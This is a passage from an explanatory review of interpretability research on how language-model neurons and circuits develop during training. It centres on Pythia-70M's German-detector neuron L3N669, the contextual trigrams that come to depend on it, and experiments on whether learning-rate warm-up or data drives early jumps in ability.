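The denominator is difficult to handle because it depends on every token so far. But six of the 12 heads spread their attention widely and have only weak preferences between tokens. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that their range is roughly the previous 50 tokens, with attention decaying exponentially. For such a head, the denominator averages over many tokens, so it changes little within a text. If a head attended evenly to *m* independent tokens, the variance of the denominator would be 1/*m* of the variance of *c* for a single token.

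Gibson therefore measured the denominators once, on a single "calibration" text, and treated them as constants. The six heads' combined contribution to a neuron's input then becomes

sum of posᵢ *v*(*x*ᵢ) over all positions *i* so far

where the positional weights are now an average for the six heads, and *v*(*x*) is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, calculated from the model's weights. Every token raises or lowers the neuron's input by an amount that depends on the token and its distance, but not on the order of the words around it.

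This resembles a standard statistical method for classifying text, called naive Bayes. To decide between two languages, one adds up the evidence from each word. For a German detector, the ideal value would be

*v*(*x*) = ln(frequency of *x* in German / frequency of *x* in English)

which is large and positive for "und", large and negative for "the", and close to zero for a comma. The neuron itself only has to apply a cutoff to the total. Because the heads average over many tokens, the detector responds with a delay. Suppose a text switches from English to German, the attention weights decay by a factor of *e* every 50 tokens, and a typical German token counts as much for German as a typical English one counts against it. The total then changes sign after 50 × ln 2, or about 35 tokens.

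The approximation works well in GPT-2 Small. Its estimates of the heads' contribution on 1,000 random web texts had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true values and left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It did worse on texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual proportion of common function words. According to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, about 100 of the 3,072 neurons in the first layer are sensitive to this kind of broad context, and most of them correspond to a recognisable topic, language or sentiment. The examples in *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* include a detector of Spanish text.

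One of Gibson's neurons, number 704, separates Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise its input the most, and tokens such as "color", "mom" and "Texas" lower it the most. The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson found its role from the model's weights rather than from examples that activated it. Neuron 300 also detects British text, but *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that its output has the opposite direction to neuron 704's and suggests that the two may cancel out.

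L3N669 may not work quite this way. Pythia represents positions by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare, so a head's preference between two tokens can change with their positions. After a preliminary look at Pythia, Gibson couldn't rule out that some heads behave like this, and he limited his analysis to models without rotation. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* argues, however, that a head can rely on the slowest rotations, where position makes little difference, and build much the same summary of the text. The fourth layer of Pythia-70M may also do more than average over tokens, since neurons in earlier layers can first combine tokens into words and phrases.

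### Why so many detectors formed and faded

Quirke and colleagues say they don't understand why the model learns so many German detectors that it hardly uses, or why most of them disappear. They compare the pattern with class-selective neurons in image models, which also appear early and then decline, but they don't claim that the cause is the same. They describe the neurons as "quickly repurposed", but their measurements establish only that the neurons stopped responding selectively to German, not that they took on another role.

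The detectors may have been a by-product. The language of a passage affects the frequency of nearly every word in it, so it should be one of the biggest differences between the summaries that attention heads produce. Producing such a summary may also take little training. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* notes that even random preferences between tokens would keep a head's denominator stable, and a new head with no strong preferences would average over the preceding tokens. Any neuron whose input weights leaned slightly in the right direction would then separate German from English, whatever else it was learning. Its German signal would fade as its other role developed. If this is right, ablating all the detectors together at checkpoint 10 should do little damage.

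Alternatively, the neurons may have been useful at first and then made one another redundant. The training pressure on each neuron to fire on German text is *d*(1 − *q*), which shrinks as the model gets better at predicting German words. In the example with 100 neurons, *q* rises from 0.50 to 0.95, so the pressure falls to about a tenth of what it was. Other training pressures could then change each neuron more easily. This explanation predicts that ablating the group early in training would substantially raise the loss, and that many of the 229 neurons had output weights that favoured German tokens around checkpoint 10. Direct logit attribution could test the second prediction without running the model on any text.

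Interference between features could explain why the model would concentrate the German signal in a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expected a feature such as language to have dedicated neurons because it coexists with so many others. If one neuron detected both German and a particular phrase, later layers would have to treat German as equally present whether the activation was medium (German alone) or high (German and the phrase). Training might therefore remove the German signal from shared neurons and leave it in a dedicated one such as L3N669. If so, the shared neurons should have kept their other roles.

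It's also possible that some of the neurons never stopped detecting languages. A neuron that responds to anything other than English would do well on a test of German against English, and a model trained mostly on English might naturally learn this distinction early. If the neuron later responded only to French, its score for German would collapse even though it had become a better language detector. Researchers could test this by running the same probes on the French, Dutch or Italian proceedings of the European Parliament.

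A complete explanation also has to account for the few neurons that kept their selectivity and gradually became important. L3N669 may have started with slightly more suitable random weights than its competitors, then benefited from the self-strengthening process described above. Quirke and colleagues studied one training run, so they couldn't tell whether a single dominant German neuron forms every time. Repeating the search in the PolyPythias copies of the 70-million-parameter model would show how often one does, and whether it tends to appear in the same layer.

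## Late 2023: how the prediction of German word sequences came to depend on that neuron

The model's predictions of German text kept growing more dependent on L3N669 long after it had become a good German detector. To find out how later layers had begun to use the neuron, Quirke and colleagues looked for particular predictions that failed without it. They found what they call contextual n-grams, which are sequences of *n* tokens that the model completes well only if a context neuron is active.

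The analysis focused on trigrams, where the model is given two tokens and has to predict the third. A trigram can be shorter than three words, because the tokenizer often splits a long German word into several tokens.

### Choosing the trigrams

Quirke and colleagues searched German parliamentary text for tokens that became much harder to predict when they ablated L3N669. A token qualified if the total increase in loss was large, the unmodified model's loss was low, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The second condition excludes tokens that even the unmodified model predicts poorly. The third excludes common German words that the neuron makes more likely directly rather than through later layers.

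In ordinary text, the model might predict the third token from the topic of the passage rather than from the two tokens before it. The researchers therefore tested each candidate trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. These random tokens show that the text is German but are otherwise meaningless, so a correct prediction has to come from the language and the two preceding tokens. The final set contained 189 trigrams.

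A companion test would put the same trigrams after random English tokens. If the trigrams are contextual, the model should stop completing them. Ablation imitates an English context by fixing L3N669 at its average English activation, but it leaves every other sign of German in place.

The selection rule guarantees some of the results. Quirke and colleagues report that ablating the neuron affects the trigrams mainly through later layers, but they had kept only trigrams for which this was true. They acknowledge cherry-picking n-grams for which the neuron matters and make no claim about n-grams in general. The timing is more informative, because the rule doesn't determine when the model learned the trigrams or when it began to depend on the neuron to predict them.

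### Prediction first, dependence later

The model learned almost all of the trigrams at about checkpoint 10 (step 512), when its general predictions of German and English text were also improving quickly. The loss on the trigrams fell only marginally over the rest of training. Until about checkpoint 30 (step 20,000), ablating L3N669 had a negligible effect on this loss, so the model had been completing the trigrams for almost 20,000 steps without needing the neuron. The effect of ablation then grew gradually, and by the end of training ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss.

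Loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token, so doubling the loss squares *p*. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and 0.2 becomes 0.04. The 10% increase on ordinary German text turns *p* into *p*^1.1, which lowers 0.5 only to 0.47.

The contrast between 100% and 10% exaggerates how special the trigrams are, because Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that already had a low loss. An increase of 1 nat raises a loss of 1 nat by 100%, but a loss of 4 nats by only 25%.

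Selection could also exaggerate the growth. If each trigram's dependence on the neuron fluctuated during training, the trigrams that depended on it most at the end would tend to have depended on it less before. The figures for ordinary German text avoid this problem because they cover all tokens, and they show at least a 25-fold increase between checkpoints 20 and 100. But the researchers also singled out L3N669 as the most important of 229 detectors, so its importance might have grown as another neuron's shrank. They found little sign of this, since most of the other detectors had little effect at any of the checkpoints they sampled.

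L3N669 kept its role until the end of the run. Other components' dependence on it can't explain why it stayed selective at first, because its F1 score was still rising when ablating it barely hurt the model's predictions. Later, this dependence may have helped preserve the role, since any change that made the neuron worse at detecting German would also have disrupted the trigram predictions.

### A second-order circuit

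Quirke and colleagues call the combination of the German neuron and the trigram circuits a second-order circuit, meaning one formed from existing circuits. In their workshop abstract, they call it a "hierarchical feature." Each part was useful before the two joined, because the German neuron raised the probability of common German words and the trigram circuits raised the probability of the right third token.

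Induction heads develop differently, because a model can continue repeated text only once two heads connect. The model could predict the German trigrams long before their circuits connected to the German neuron, and the connection hardly improved the predictions. It made them more fragile, because damage to one neuron could now ruin them. Why would training produce such a connection?

Part of the answer may be that knowing the language adds little once the model has seen the first two tokens. Suppose a pair of tokens occurs in German text a fraction *r* of the time, and a certain third token follows it with probability *q* in German and never in English. If the model ignores the language, the best probability it can give that token is *rq*. If it knows that the text is German, it can give *q*. On German text, knowing the language therefore reduces the loss by

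−ln(*rq*) − (−ln *q*) = −ln *r*

The gain is 0.01 nats for a pair that is German 99% of the time and 0.69 nats for a pair that is equally common in both languages. One ambiguous pair is "war in", which might be followed by "der" in German, where it means "was in", and by "Iraq" in English. The flat loss on the 189 trigrams suggests that most of them begin with unmistakably German pairs, or that the model could already identify the language from some other source.

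Grokking, which Quirke and colleagues mention as related work, is a partial precedent for a change of mechanism after performance has levelled off. In grokking, a network that is already almost perfect on its training data switches to a mechanism that also works on new data. That switch is obviously useful, whereas the benefit of the second-order circuit is still unclear.

### The interference conjecture

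Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference. The model probably stores n-grams in superposition, so unrelated text may partly match a German n-gram and activate its circuit. If the circuit also needs a signal from the German neuron, it stays inactive in English text.

In an appendix on how such combinations could work, Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only when two features are present together. If *x* and *y* are each 1 when their feature is present and 0 otherwise, the neuron can compute

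max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

The result is 1 if both features are present and 0 if either is missing. Adding the German neuron's signal *g* as a third condition gives max(0, *x* + *y* + *g* − 2), which is positive only if the two tokens occur in German text.

An invented example shows how training could move from the first arrangement to the second. Suppose that one unit in a later layer completes a particular trigram, and that its output is

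max(0, evidence + *c* − threshold)

where the evidence comes from the two preceding tokens and *c* is what the German neuron contributes on German text. On English text, or after ablation, the contribution is zero.

Early in training, *c* is zero and the threshold is 1.5. The right German pair provides evidence of 3, so the output is 1.5. An English phrase that partly resembles the pair provides evidence of 1.8, so the unit wrongly outputs 0.3, which makes a German token slightly more likely in the middle of an English sentence.

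Later, the threshold is 3.5 and the German neuron contributes 2. On German text the output is still 1.5 (3 + 2 − 3.5). The English phrase now falls short of the threshold, so the unit no longer misfires on it. But if a researcher ablates the German neuron, the German pair's evidence of 3 also falls short, and the unit does not fire.

Training doesn't have to get there in one jump. It can raise the threshold and the contribution together, and the output on German text stays the same throughout:

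| German neuron's contribution *c* | Threshold | Output on German | Output on the English phrase | Output on German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The example reproduces the puzzling pattern, in which predictions on German stay steady while dependence on the neuron gradually increases. It also shows why the loss on German trigrams might not reveal any benefit, since the improvement is in English text. But it only illustrates the conjecture, because Quirke and colleagues didn't measure thresholds, contributions or misfires in Pythia.

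The example also shows a gap in the conjecture. The misfire disappears when *c* reaches 0.3, and nothing in the example would push *c* higher. At 0.3, ablation lowers the unit's output only from 1.5 to 1.2. For the unit to depend fully on the German neuron, *c* must reach 1.5, and interference would push it that far only if some English text provided evidence as strong as the real German pair. Ambiguous pairs such as "war in" would do so, but the flat loss suggests that few of the chosen trigrams are of this kind.

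Shared neurons could explain this dependence. If the same neurons help to recognise a German trigram and an unrelated English phrase, the English phrase may activate them as strongly as the German one. Gurnee and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which each of 100 neurons responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text never occur together, so later layers can use the context to distinguish the features. A German neuron could provide similar context for neurons shared between languages.

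However, Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron can detect "social security" from one signal for each word, so its activation is much higher on the phrase than on anything else. If German trigrams are equally easy to separate from English text, a simple threshold would prevent most misfires, and the German neuron would contribute little more.

A newer kind of language model has something similar built in. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a table from which a model retrieves a stored vector for the last two or three tokens. Different n-grams can share an entry, and the same n-gram can have different meanings, so the retrieved vector may not suit the text. The designers therefore multiply it by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate:

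gate = σ(**h** · **k** / √*d*)

Here **h** is the normalised running state, **k** is a normalised vector computed from the retrieved one, *d* is their length, and σ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector conflicts with the context, the gate moves towards zero.

Adding Engram to a model with 3 billion parameters lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.768. Removing the gate was among the three design changes that increased the loss most. A single Engram module worked better in the second layer than in the first, where the running state doesn't yet contain information from earlier tokens for the gate to use.

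These results make it more plausible that context can improve a memory for n-grams, but they don't test the conjecture about Pythia. Engram has a gate by design, and its way of sharing entries creates collisions that an ordinary transformer may not have. A more direct test would fix the German neuron, L3N669, at its average activation on German text while Pythia reads English. If the neuron normally prevents misfires, they should return, and the loss on English should rise through the later layers.

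### Other reasons for dependence to grow

The model may have used the language of the text to predict the trigrams from the start, but with many neurons supplying that information. Ablating L3N669 would then have done little harm early on, because the other neurons could compensate. If later layers gradually came to rely on L3N669 instead, as the best detector, its importance would grow without any change in how well the model predicted the trigrams.

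The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since most of the early German detectors had faded by checkpoint 15, though the trigrams' dependence on L3N669 became noticeable only around checkpoint 30. But some detectors remained, and later layers may have been slow to shift from relying on several neurons to relying on one. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar pattern in the larger Pythia-1B, where the causal effects for a grammatical task broadly became concentrated in fewer neurons over training.

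Ablating all the remaining German detectors together at checkpoint 20 would help distinguish the two explanations. If the trigrams already depended on a shared German signal, the loss on them should rise sharply. If the interference explanation is right, their circuits did not yet depend on a German signal, so the loss should rise much less.

The neuron's signal strength could also have changed. The effect of ablation depends on the gap between the neuron's typical activations on German and on English, which the F1 score doesn't measure. If every activation doubled, the probe's cutoff would double too, and its errors would stay the same. A larger gap would make ablation more harmful even if nothing in the later layers had changed. Measuring the average activation on both languages at each checkpoint would show how much of the growth this explains.

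### How the result bears on the quantization model

The early part of this development fits the quantization model fairly well, because the language model learned the trigrams quickly, although Quirke and colleagues point out that the learning-rate warm-up may have caused the sudden improvement. The quantization model has more difficulty explaining why the circuits joined.

Under the quantization model, the importance of a shared neuron can grow gradually, but it should grow fastest at the start. If the skills that need L3N669 are spread evenly among common and rare ones, ablating it at step 10,000 should have at least a ninth of the effect it has at step 90,000. Ablation at the later step increased the loss by over 10%, so the increase at step 10,000 should be at least 1.1%, but Quirke and colleagues measured 0.4%.

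The model had learned the trigrams by about checkpoint 10, but its predictions of them came to depend on the neuron only tens of thousands of steps later. This contradicts the explanation that the skills that need the neuron are mostly rare ones, which the model learned late.

A better defence treats the connection between the German neuron and each trigram as a further skill. Each connection might form suddenly, but at a different time, so the average over 189 trigrams would rise smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It divides the overall loss into the losses on individual examples and finds many sudden improvements that the average hides. Even the loss on one example can combine several sudden improvements and look smooth.

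Plotting a separate curve for each of the 189 trigrams would partly test whether the connections form suddenly or gradually. If each connection forms in a single jump, the trigrams should fall into two groups halfway through: those that ablation barely affects and those that already depend fully on the neuron. If the connections form gradually, most trigrams should be somewhere in between. Several small jumps per trigram would be much harder to distinguish from gradual change.

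This defence still needs an explanation of what the connections are for, because Michaud and colleagues count only skills that reduce the loss, and the connections barely reduced it on the trigrams. They could still count as a skill if they improved predictions on English text, as the interference conjecture suggests, and that benefit could be too small to notice in the overall loss.

Quirke and colleagues say that their result complicates the quantization model, but they do not claim that it falsifies the model. They suggest that circuits which reorganise a model's internal mechanisms may develop differently from circuits that directly lower the loss. Michaud and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that scaling might entirely change what a network learns rather than just add new skills to the old ones.

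The result is therefore moderate evidence against the idea that all learning happens in jumps, and stronger evidence against using a model's performance to determine when it changed internally. A researcher who watched only the trigram loss would have concluded that little happened after checkpoint 10. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes more generally that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

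### One neuron in one small model

This evidence comes from one neuron in one training run of a 70-million-parameter model. Nobody appears to have published a replication for another language, model size or random seed. Related studies address different questions. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows circuits through the checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but for tasks such as working out which person in a sentence receives an object. *CRANE* (2026) uses interventions to test whether neurons associated with a language are necessary for it, but in fully trained multilingual models.

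The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia-70M would be a convenient place to start, since ablating it has an effect of roughly the same size. Researchers could use the same checkpoints and selection rule to see whether the model also learns French trigrams before it comes to depend on the neuron.

It would also help to choose some trigrams without regard to the German neuron, because Quirke and colleagues' set can't be used to tell what share of German trigrams come to depend on it, or whether the rest stay independent of it until the end of training. The researchers are confident that contextual n-grams are an important function of the neuron, but they don't know whether it has other functions.

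The later half of the circuit is less well understood than the German neuron. In their abstract, Quirke and colleagues describe "late layer neurons" that recognise and continue German n-grams, which suggests one neuron for each sequence. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the contextual n-grams are not aligned with individual neurons. Both statements can be true if several neurons recognise each trigram together, much as three neurons together identified "social security". The unit in the worked example would then stand for a combination of neurons.

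Measuring the indirect effect doesn't identify that combination, because it lumps all the later neurons and attention heads together.

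## 2024 to 2026: whether the training schedule or the data causes the early jump

The neuron L3N669 became selective for German at around checkpoint 10 (step 512), when Pythia-70M also learned the German trigrams and gained most of its general ability. The learning rate was still warming up and had reached only about a third of its maximum. Quirke and colleagues therefore asked whether the change was a natural stage of learning or an artefact of the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates.

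The schedule and the data are both plausible causes. Many abilities may appear together because the updates have just become large enough to produce them all, in which case a different schedule should delay them or make them appear at different times. Or they may appear together because learning the most common patterns in text reduces the loss most, so a model learns those patterns first under any reasonable schedule. A single run can't separate the two explanations, because the learning rate and the amount of text the model has seen rise together. An experiment has to vary either the schedule or the data while keeping the other fixed.

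Suppose the warm-up takes 14,300 steps instead of 1,430. If the jump depends on how much text the model has seen, it should stay near step 512. If the learning rate has to reach a certain level, the jump should move to about step 5,120. It might also depend on how far the weights have moved in total, which is very roughly the sum of the learning rates so far. After *t* steps of a linear warm-up that lasts *W* steps, this sum is

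sum ≈ η_max *t*² / (2*W*)

where η_max is the maximum learning rate. When *W* is ten times as large, *t* has to be √10 (about 3.2) times as large to give the same sum, so the jump should come near step 1,600.

### Retraining Pythia with a slower warm-up

Belrose, Quirke and colleagues retrained Pythia models of 14 and 70 million parameters with a 14,300-step warm-up. They measured the models' loss on artificial text at successive checkpoints. Some of this text contained tokens at their usual frequencies but in random order. In the rest, each token depended only on the one, two or three tokens before it, with probabilities taken from Pythia's training data. They used 4,096 sequences of each kind.

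The loss on such text has a simple interpretation:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence between the text's statistics and the model's predictions

The entropy, the randomness that no model can predict, is 2.89 bits per byte for the single-token text and 2.04 for the two-token text. It stays the same throughout training, so any change in the loss comes from the model moving towards or away from the text's statistics.

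In the standard Pythia models, the loss on single-token text was lowest between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, then fell again. The loss on two-token text followed a similar curve, with a later and lower trough. The loss on three-token text levelled off instead of rising. A model that has learned to use context will do worse on text where context doesn't help predict the next token, which would explain the rise. Belrose and colleagues think the loss later fell because the models also learned to adapt to this unusual text as they processed it. By step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions improved somewhat over the course of a single-token sequence, and after step 8,000 they improved more.

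The German trigrams fit this timetable, since Pythia-70M learned them after the trough for single-token statistics, as its predictions came to reflect longer sequences.

Lengthening the warm-up did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves, so Pythia's short warm-up doesn't seem to cause the progression from simple to longer statistics. The random seed also had very little effect in a comparison of nine seeds for each of three small model sizes. Belrose and colleagues found a similar progression in image classifiers, which relied on average pixel values and pairwise correlations before finer structure. To check that the optimiser wasn't responsible, they trained one family of these classifiers with a different optimiser and no warm-up.

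But a delay can shift the curve without changing its shape. If each interval on the time axis represents a doubling of the number of steps, a delay by a factor of 3.2 moves the whole curve less than two intervals to the right. The result is good evidence that the warm-up doesn't create the stages, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't affect their timing.

The evidence from Belrose and colleagues about the German neuron is also indirect, because they did not track any neurons. Models trained under the two schedules could learn n-grams at the same times but develop German detectors at different times or in different numbers. Searching the slow-warm-up version of Pythia-70M for German detectors would test this. If the schedule causes the early wave of detectors, the wave should be smaller, later or more spread out in that version.

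### The same order in other architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends the behavioural evidence to models that aren't transformers. The researchers trained three kinds of model on the same web text: Pythia's transformer, a state-space model called Mamba and a recurrent network called RWKV. They used six seeds for each and saved 73 checkpoints per run, 1,314 in total. For a given seed, all three architectures received the same sequences at the same steps.

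At selected checkpoints, the researchers compared the log-probability that a model gave each of about 78,000 words in context with estimates from simple word counts. The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with the statistics of two-, three-, four- and five-word sequences, in that order. The existing Pythia and GPT-2 models they tested, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the newly trained models correlated with one another at 0.93 or above, even between architectures.

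So the order of the stages seems to come mainly from the task of predicting text. Knowing a word's overall frequency helps with prediction throughout a text and requires no context, while knowing a particular five-word sequence helps only in the rare places it occurs.

The timing was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally entered the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. The models trained on web text generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, even though they processed about 0.5 million tokens per step and Pythia about 2 million. The stages therefore didn't begin at the same number of steps or tokens in every model. Since these groups of models differ in several ways at once, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the learning-rate schedule.

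### Suppressing one kind of attention

Stronger evidence about causes comes from interfering with a particular mechanism during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did with selective neurons in image models. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this with attention heads in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured this by picking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest attention fell on the correct word.

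This syntactic attention rose abruptly in ordinary training, during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on a grammar test rose soon afterwards. BERT's warm-up had ended at step 10,000, and its learning rate was slowly falling when the attention rose, so a model can change suddenly without a rising learning rate.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

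loss = word-prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the results were as follows:

| Training | Word-prediction loss | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Attention encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
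| Attention suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Models with suppressed attention never showed the jump in grammatical ability. Their loss fell quickly at around step 6,000, when they apparently learned to use more distant context. Models with and without the suppression had the same warm-up, but the grammatical jump came before it ended and the fall in loss came long after. The timing of a jump can therefore depend on what a model is able to learn, even if the schedule stays fixed.

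The intervention had lasting effects. After a brief suppression, models developed syntactic attention sooner and more strongly, although their small advantage in loss faded with longer training. The jump never occurred in models that underwent a long suppression. Lifting the suppression in the middle of the alternative jump gave the worst results.

The penalty may have affected more than syntactic attention, because it applies to attention between related words whatever its purpose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely associated structure could be responsible. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because natural differences between runs may be too small to matter, but it means the evidence for a causal role comes from the intervention. Chen and colleagues also concede that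 the jumps might disappear with a better architecture and optimiser settings.

Nobody appears to have tried the equivalent on L3N669, the German neuron. One could penalise the difference between its average activations on German and English, then check whether another neuron took over its role and whether the model got worse at predicting German trigrams.

### Changing the batches and the data

Changing the training text itself can also alter a jump. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small two-layer models with different numbers of sequences per update (*B*) and tokens per sequence (*C*). They found that the number of updates before induction heads appear is approximately

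*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

The size of the model made no significant difference, and the formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models of up to 7 billion parameters. For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 390 updates, just before checkpoint 10. They are therefore probably part of the same early burst of learning as the German trigrams. The formula has no term for the length of the warm-up, so its accuracy doesn't show whether warm-up matters.

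Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping *B* and *C* fixed. More repetition made induction heads form more abruptly but had no significant effect on when they started to form. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, the heads didn't form at all. In these experiments, the timing of the jump depended mostly on the batch settings, but the data determined whether it happened and how abrupt it was.

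In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) varied the amount of data instead. They trained a small version of BERT on fixed sets of between 1,000 and 60,000 passages, with the same 1,000-step warm-up, and took the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on held-out text. Syntactic attention was weak in models trained on small sets and rose sharply over a limited range of sizes. Models with too little data began to memorise it before the jump could occur. Since every run had the same warm-up, a warm-up is evidently not enough to produce the jump.

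Catteau and colleagues repeated the experiment with learning rates from half to four times the original. Syntactic attention emerged at all of them, but the amount of data it required varied with the learning rate. They attribute this variation to choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which makes the result depend on the path that training takes. They ran only two seeds for each learning rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

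Their mathematical analysis of a much simpler attention layer suggests how data and training time might be related. The layer has to find one informative token among random ones. Let *m* be the alignment between an attention head and the hidden feature that marks the informative token. When *m* is small, aligning the head slightly lowers the average error by *Cm*²/2, where *C* is now a constant that depends on the data and the architecture. Training on a fixed dataset also penalises large weights, at a cost of λ*m*²/2, where λ is now the strength of that penalty. If α is the number of training examples divided by the length of the token vectors, the part of the training objective that depends on *m* is

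(λ − α*C*) *m*²/2

Alignment therefore pays only when α exceeds λ/*C*. Below that amount of data, the best solution is to ignore the feature.

Now suppose that the layer sees new examples all the time, with no penalty on its weights. The alignment grows in proportion to itself:

*m*(τ) = *m*(0) e^(*C*τ)

Here τ is training time, and the time needed to reach a visible level is proportional to 1/*C*. *C* sets both the amount of data and the time required, though strictly this holds only when the penalty is strong and the initial weights are very small.

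The equation also shows how steady growth can look sudden. If the growth rate is constant, *m* takes as long to go from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 0.1. On a graph with a linear scale, the first period looks flat and the second looks like a sudden jump.

A learning-rate schedule would enter this equation through τ, which advances further per step when the learning rate is higher. During a linear warm-up, τ grows with the square of the number of steps, so the takeoff becomes sharper. If Pythia's neurons behaved similarly, the data would determine which features are worth learning and roughly in what order, while the warm-up would affect when they appear and how close together. No experiment has tested this for neurons, and Pythia's optimiser is more complicated than the one in the analysis.

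### How spacing and scoring make change look sudden

The jump at checkpoint 10 also depends on how researchers plot it, because the gaps between Pythia's early checkpoints keep doubling. Suppose that an ability improves by exactly the same amount at every step until it is complete at step 1,000:

| Checkpoint index | Training step | Progress | Gain since previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 6% | 3 points |
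| 8 | 128 | 13% | 6 points |
| 9 | 256 | 26% | 13 points |
| 10 | 512 | 51% | 26 points |
| 11 | 1,000 | 100% | 49 points |
| 12 | 2,000 | 100% | 0 points |

This perfectly steady improvement looks like a jump centred on checkpoint 10 when plotted against the checkpoint index. It would still count as a phase transition in the sense that it takes up a small part of training, but the graph is not evidence that anything abrupt happened within those steps. Dahiya's retrained Pythia-160M has a checkpoint every 50 steps in this stretch, which would allow a much closer look at its own German detectors.

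Which of two runs forms induction heads earlier can depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, using four times as many sequences per step makes the heads appear after 40% fewer steps but 2.4 times as many tokens.

Chen and colleagues located the jumps in BERT with a formula that avoids uneven spacing. For a measurement *f* and a fixed number of steps Δ, they looked for the step *t* that maximises

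[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

This is the point where the curve bends upwards most. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so finding it doesn't establish that there was a jump, only when any jump would have happened. The researchers therefore also plotted their results against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting values, and the approximate length of the path the weights had travelled. The jumps remained, which makes it unlikely that unusually large updates had compressed a gradual change into a few steps.

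Scores with a threshold can have a similar effect. Accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the model ranks the right token first. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a model could move the right token from 50,257th place to second without improving its accuracy. In the run they used to compare measures, accuracy rose slightly after the right token's average rank improved, though both changed abruptly. Chen and colleagues replaced their accuracy scores with the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, and still found clear jumps.

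The loss on the German trigrams has no threshold, so its early fall isn't a threshold artefact. The German neuron's F1 score is more misleading because it flattens near 1. If the neuron's activations on each language followed bell curves of equal width, a rise in F1 from 0.90 to 0.97 would mean the gap between the two averages had widened from about 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations. Almost a third of the final separation would have developed between checkpoints 13 and 30, where the F1 curve looks nearly flat.

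## 2025: when neurons tied to grammar, rare words and single concepts appear

The German neuron, L3N669, has an unusually clear role. In 2025, researchers used saved checkpoints to study neurons tied to grammar, neurons with a large influence on rare words, and one dimension of a model's running state that responds to "work". Their estimates of when these roles appear range from a few million to about 50 billion training tokens. The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things, and the way they chose the neurons may also contribute.

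### Wasserstein neurons

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, chose neurons without deciding in advance what they should respond to. They looked at each neuron's summed input, **r** · **x**, before the activation function. Over a large body of text, a typical neuron's sums form roughly a bell curve, but a few neurons' sums have several humps or a long tail.

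To measure the difference, the researchers shifted and rescaled each neuron's sums to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve. In its simplest form, this is the average distance the values would have to move to form the bell curve:

WD = ∫₀¹ |*Q*(*u*) − Φ⁻¹(*u*)| d*u*

Here *Q*(*u*) is the value that a fraction *u* of the neuron's sums fall below, and Φ⁻¹(*u*) is the corresponding value for the bell curve. A neuron whose sums follow the bell curve exactly scores 0. One whose sums are −1 half the time and +1 the other half scores about 0.54. Wasserstein neurons are the highest-scoring neurons, usually the top 1% of a layer.

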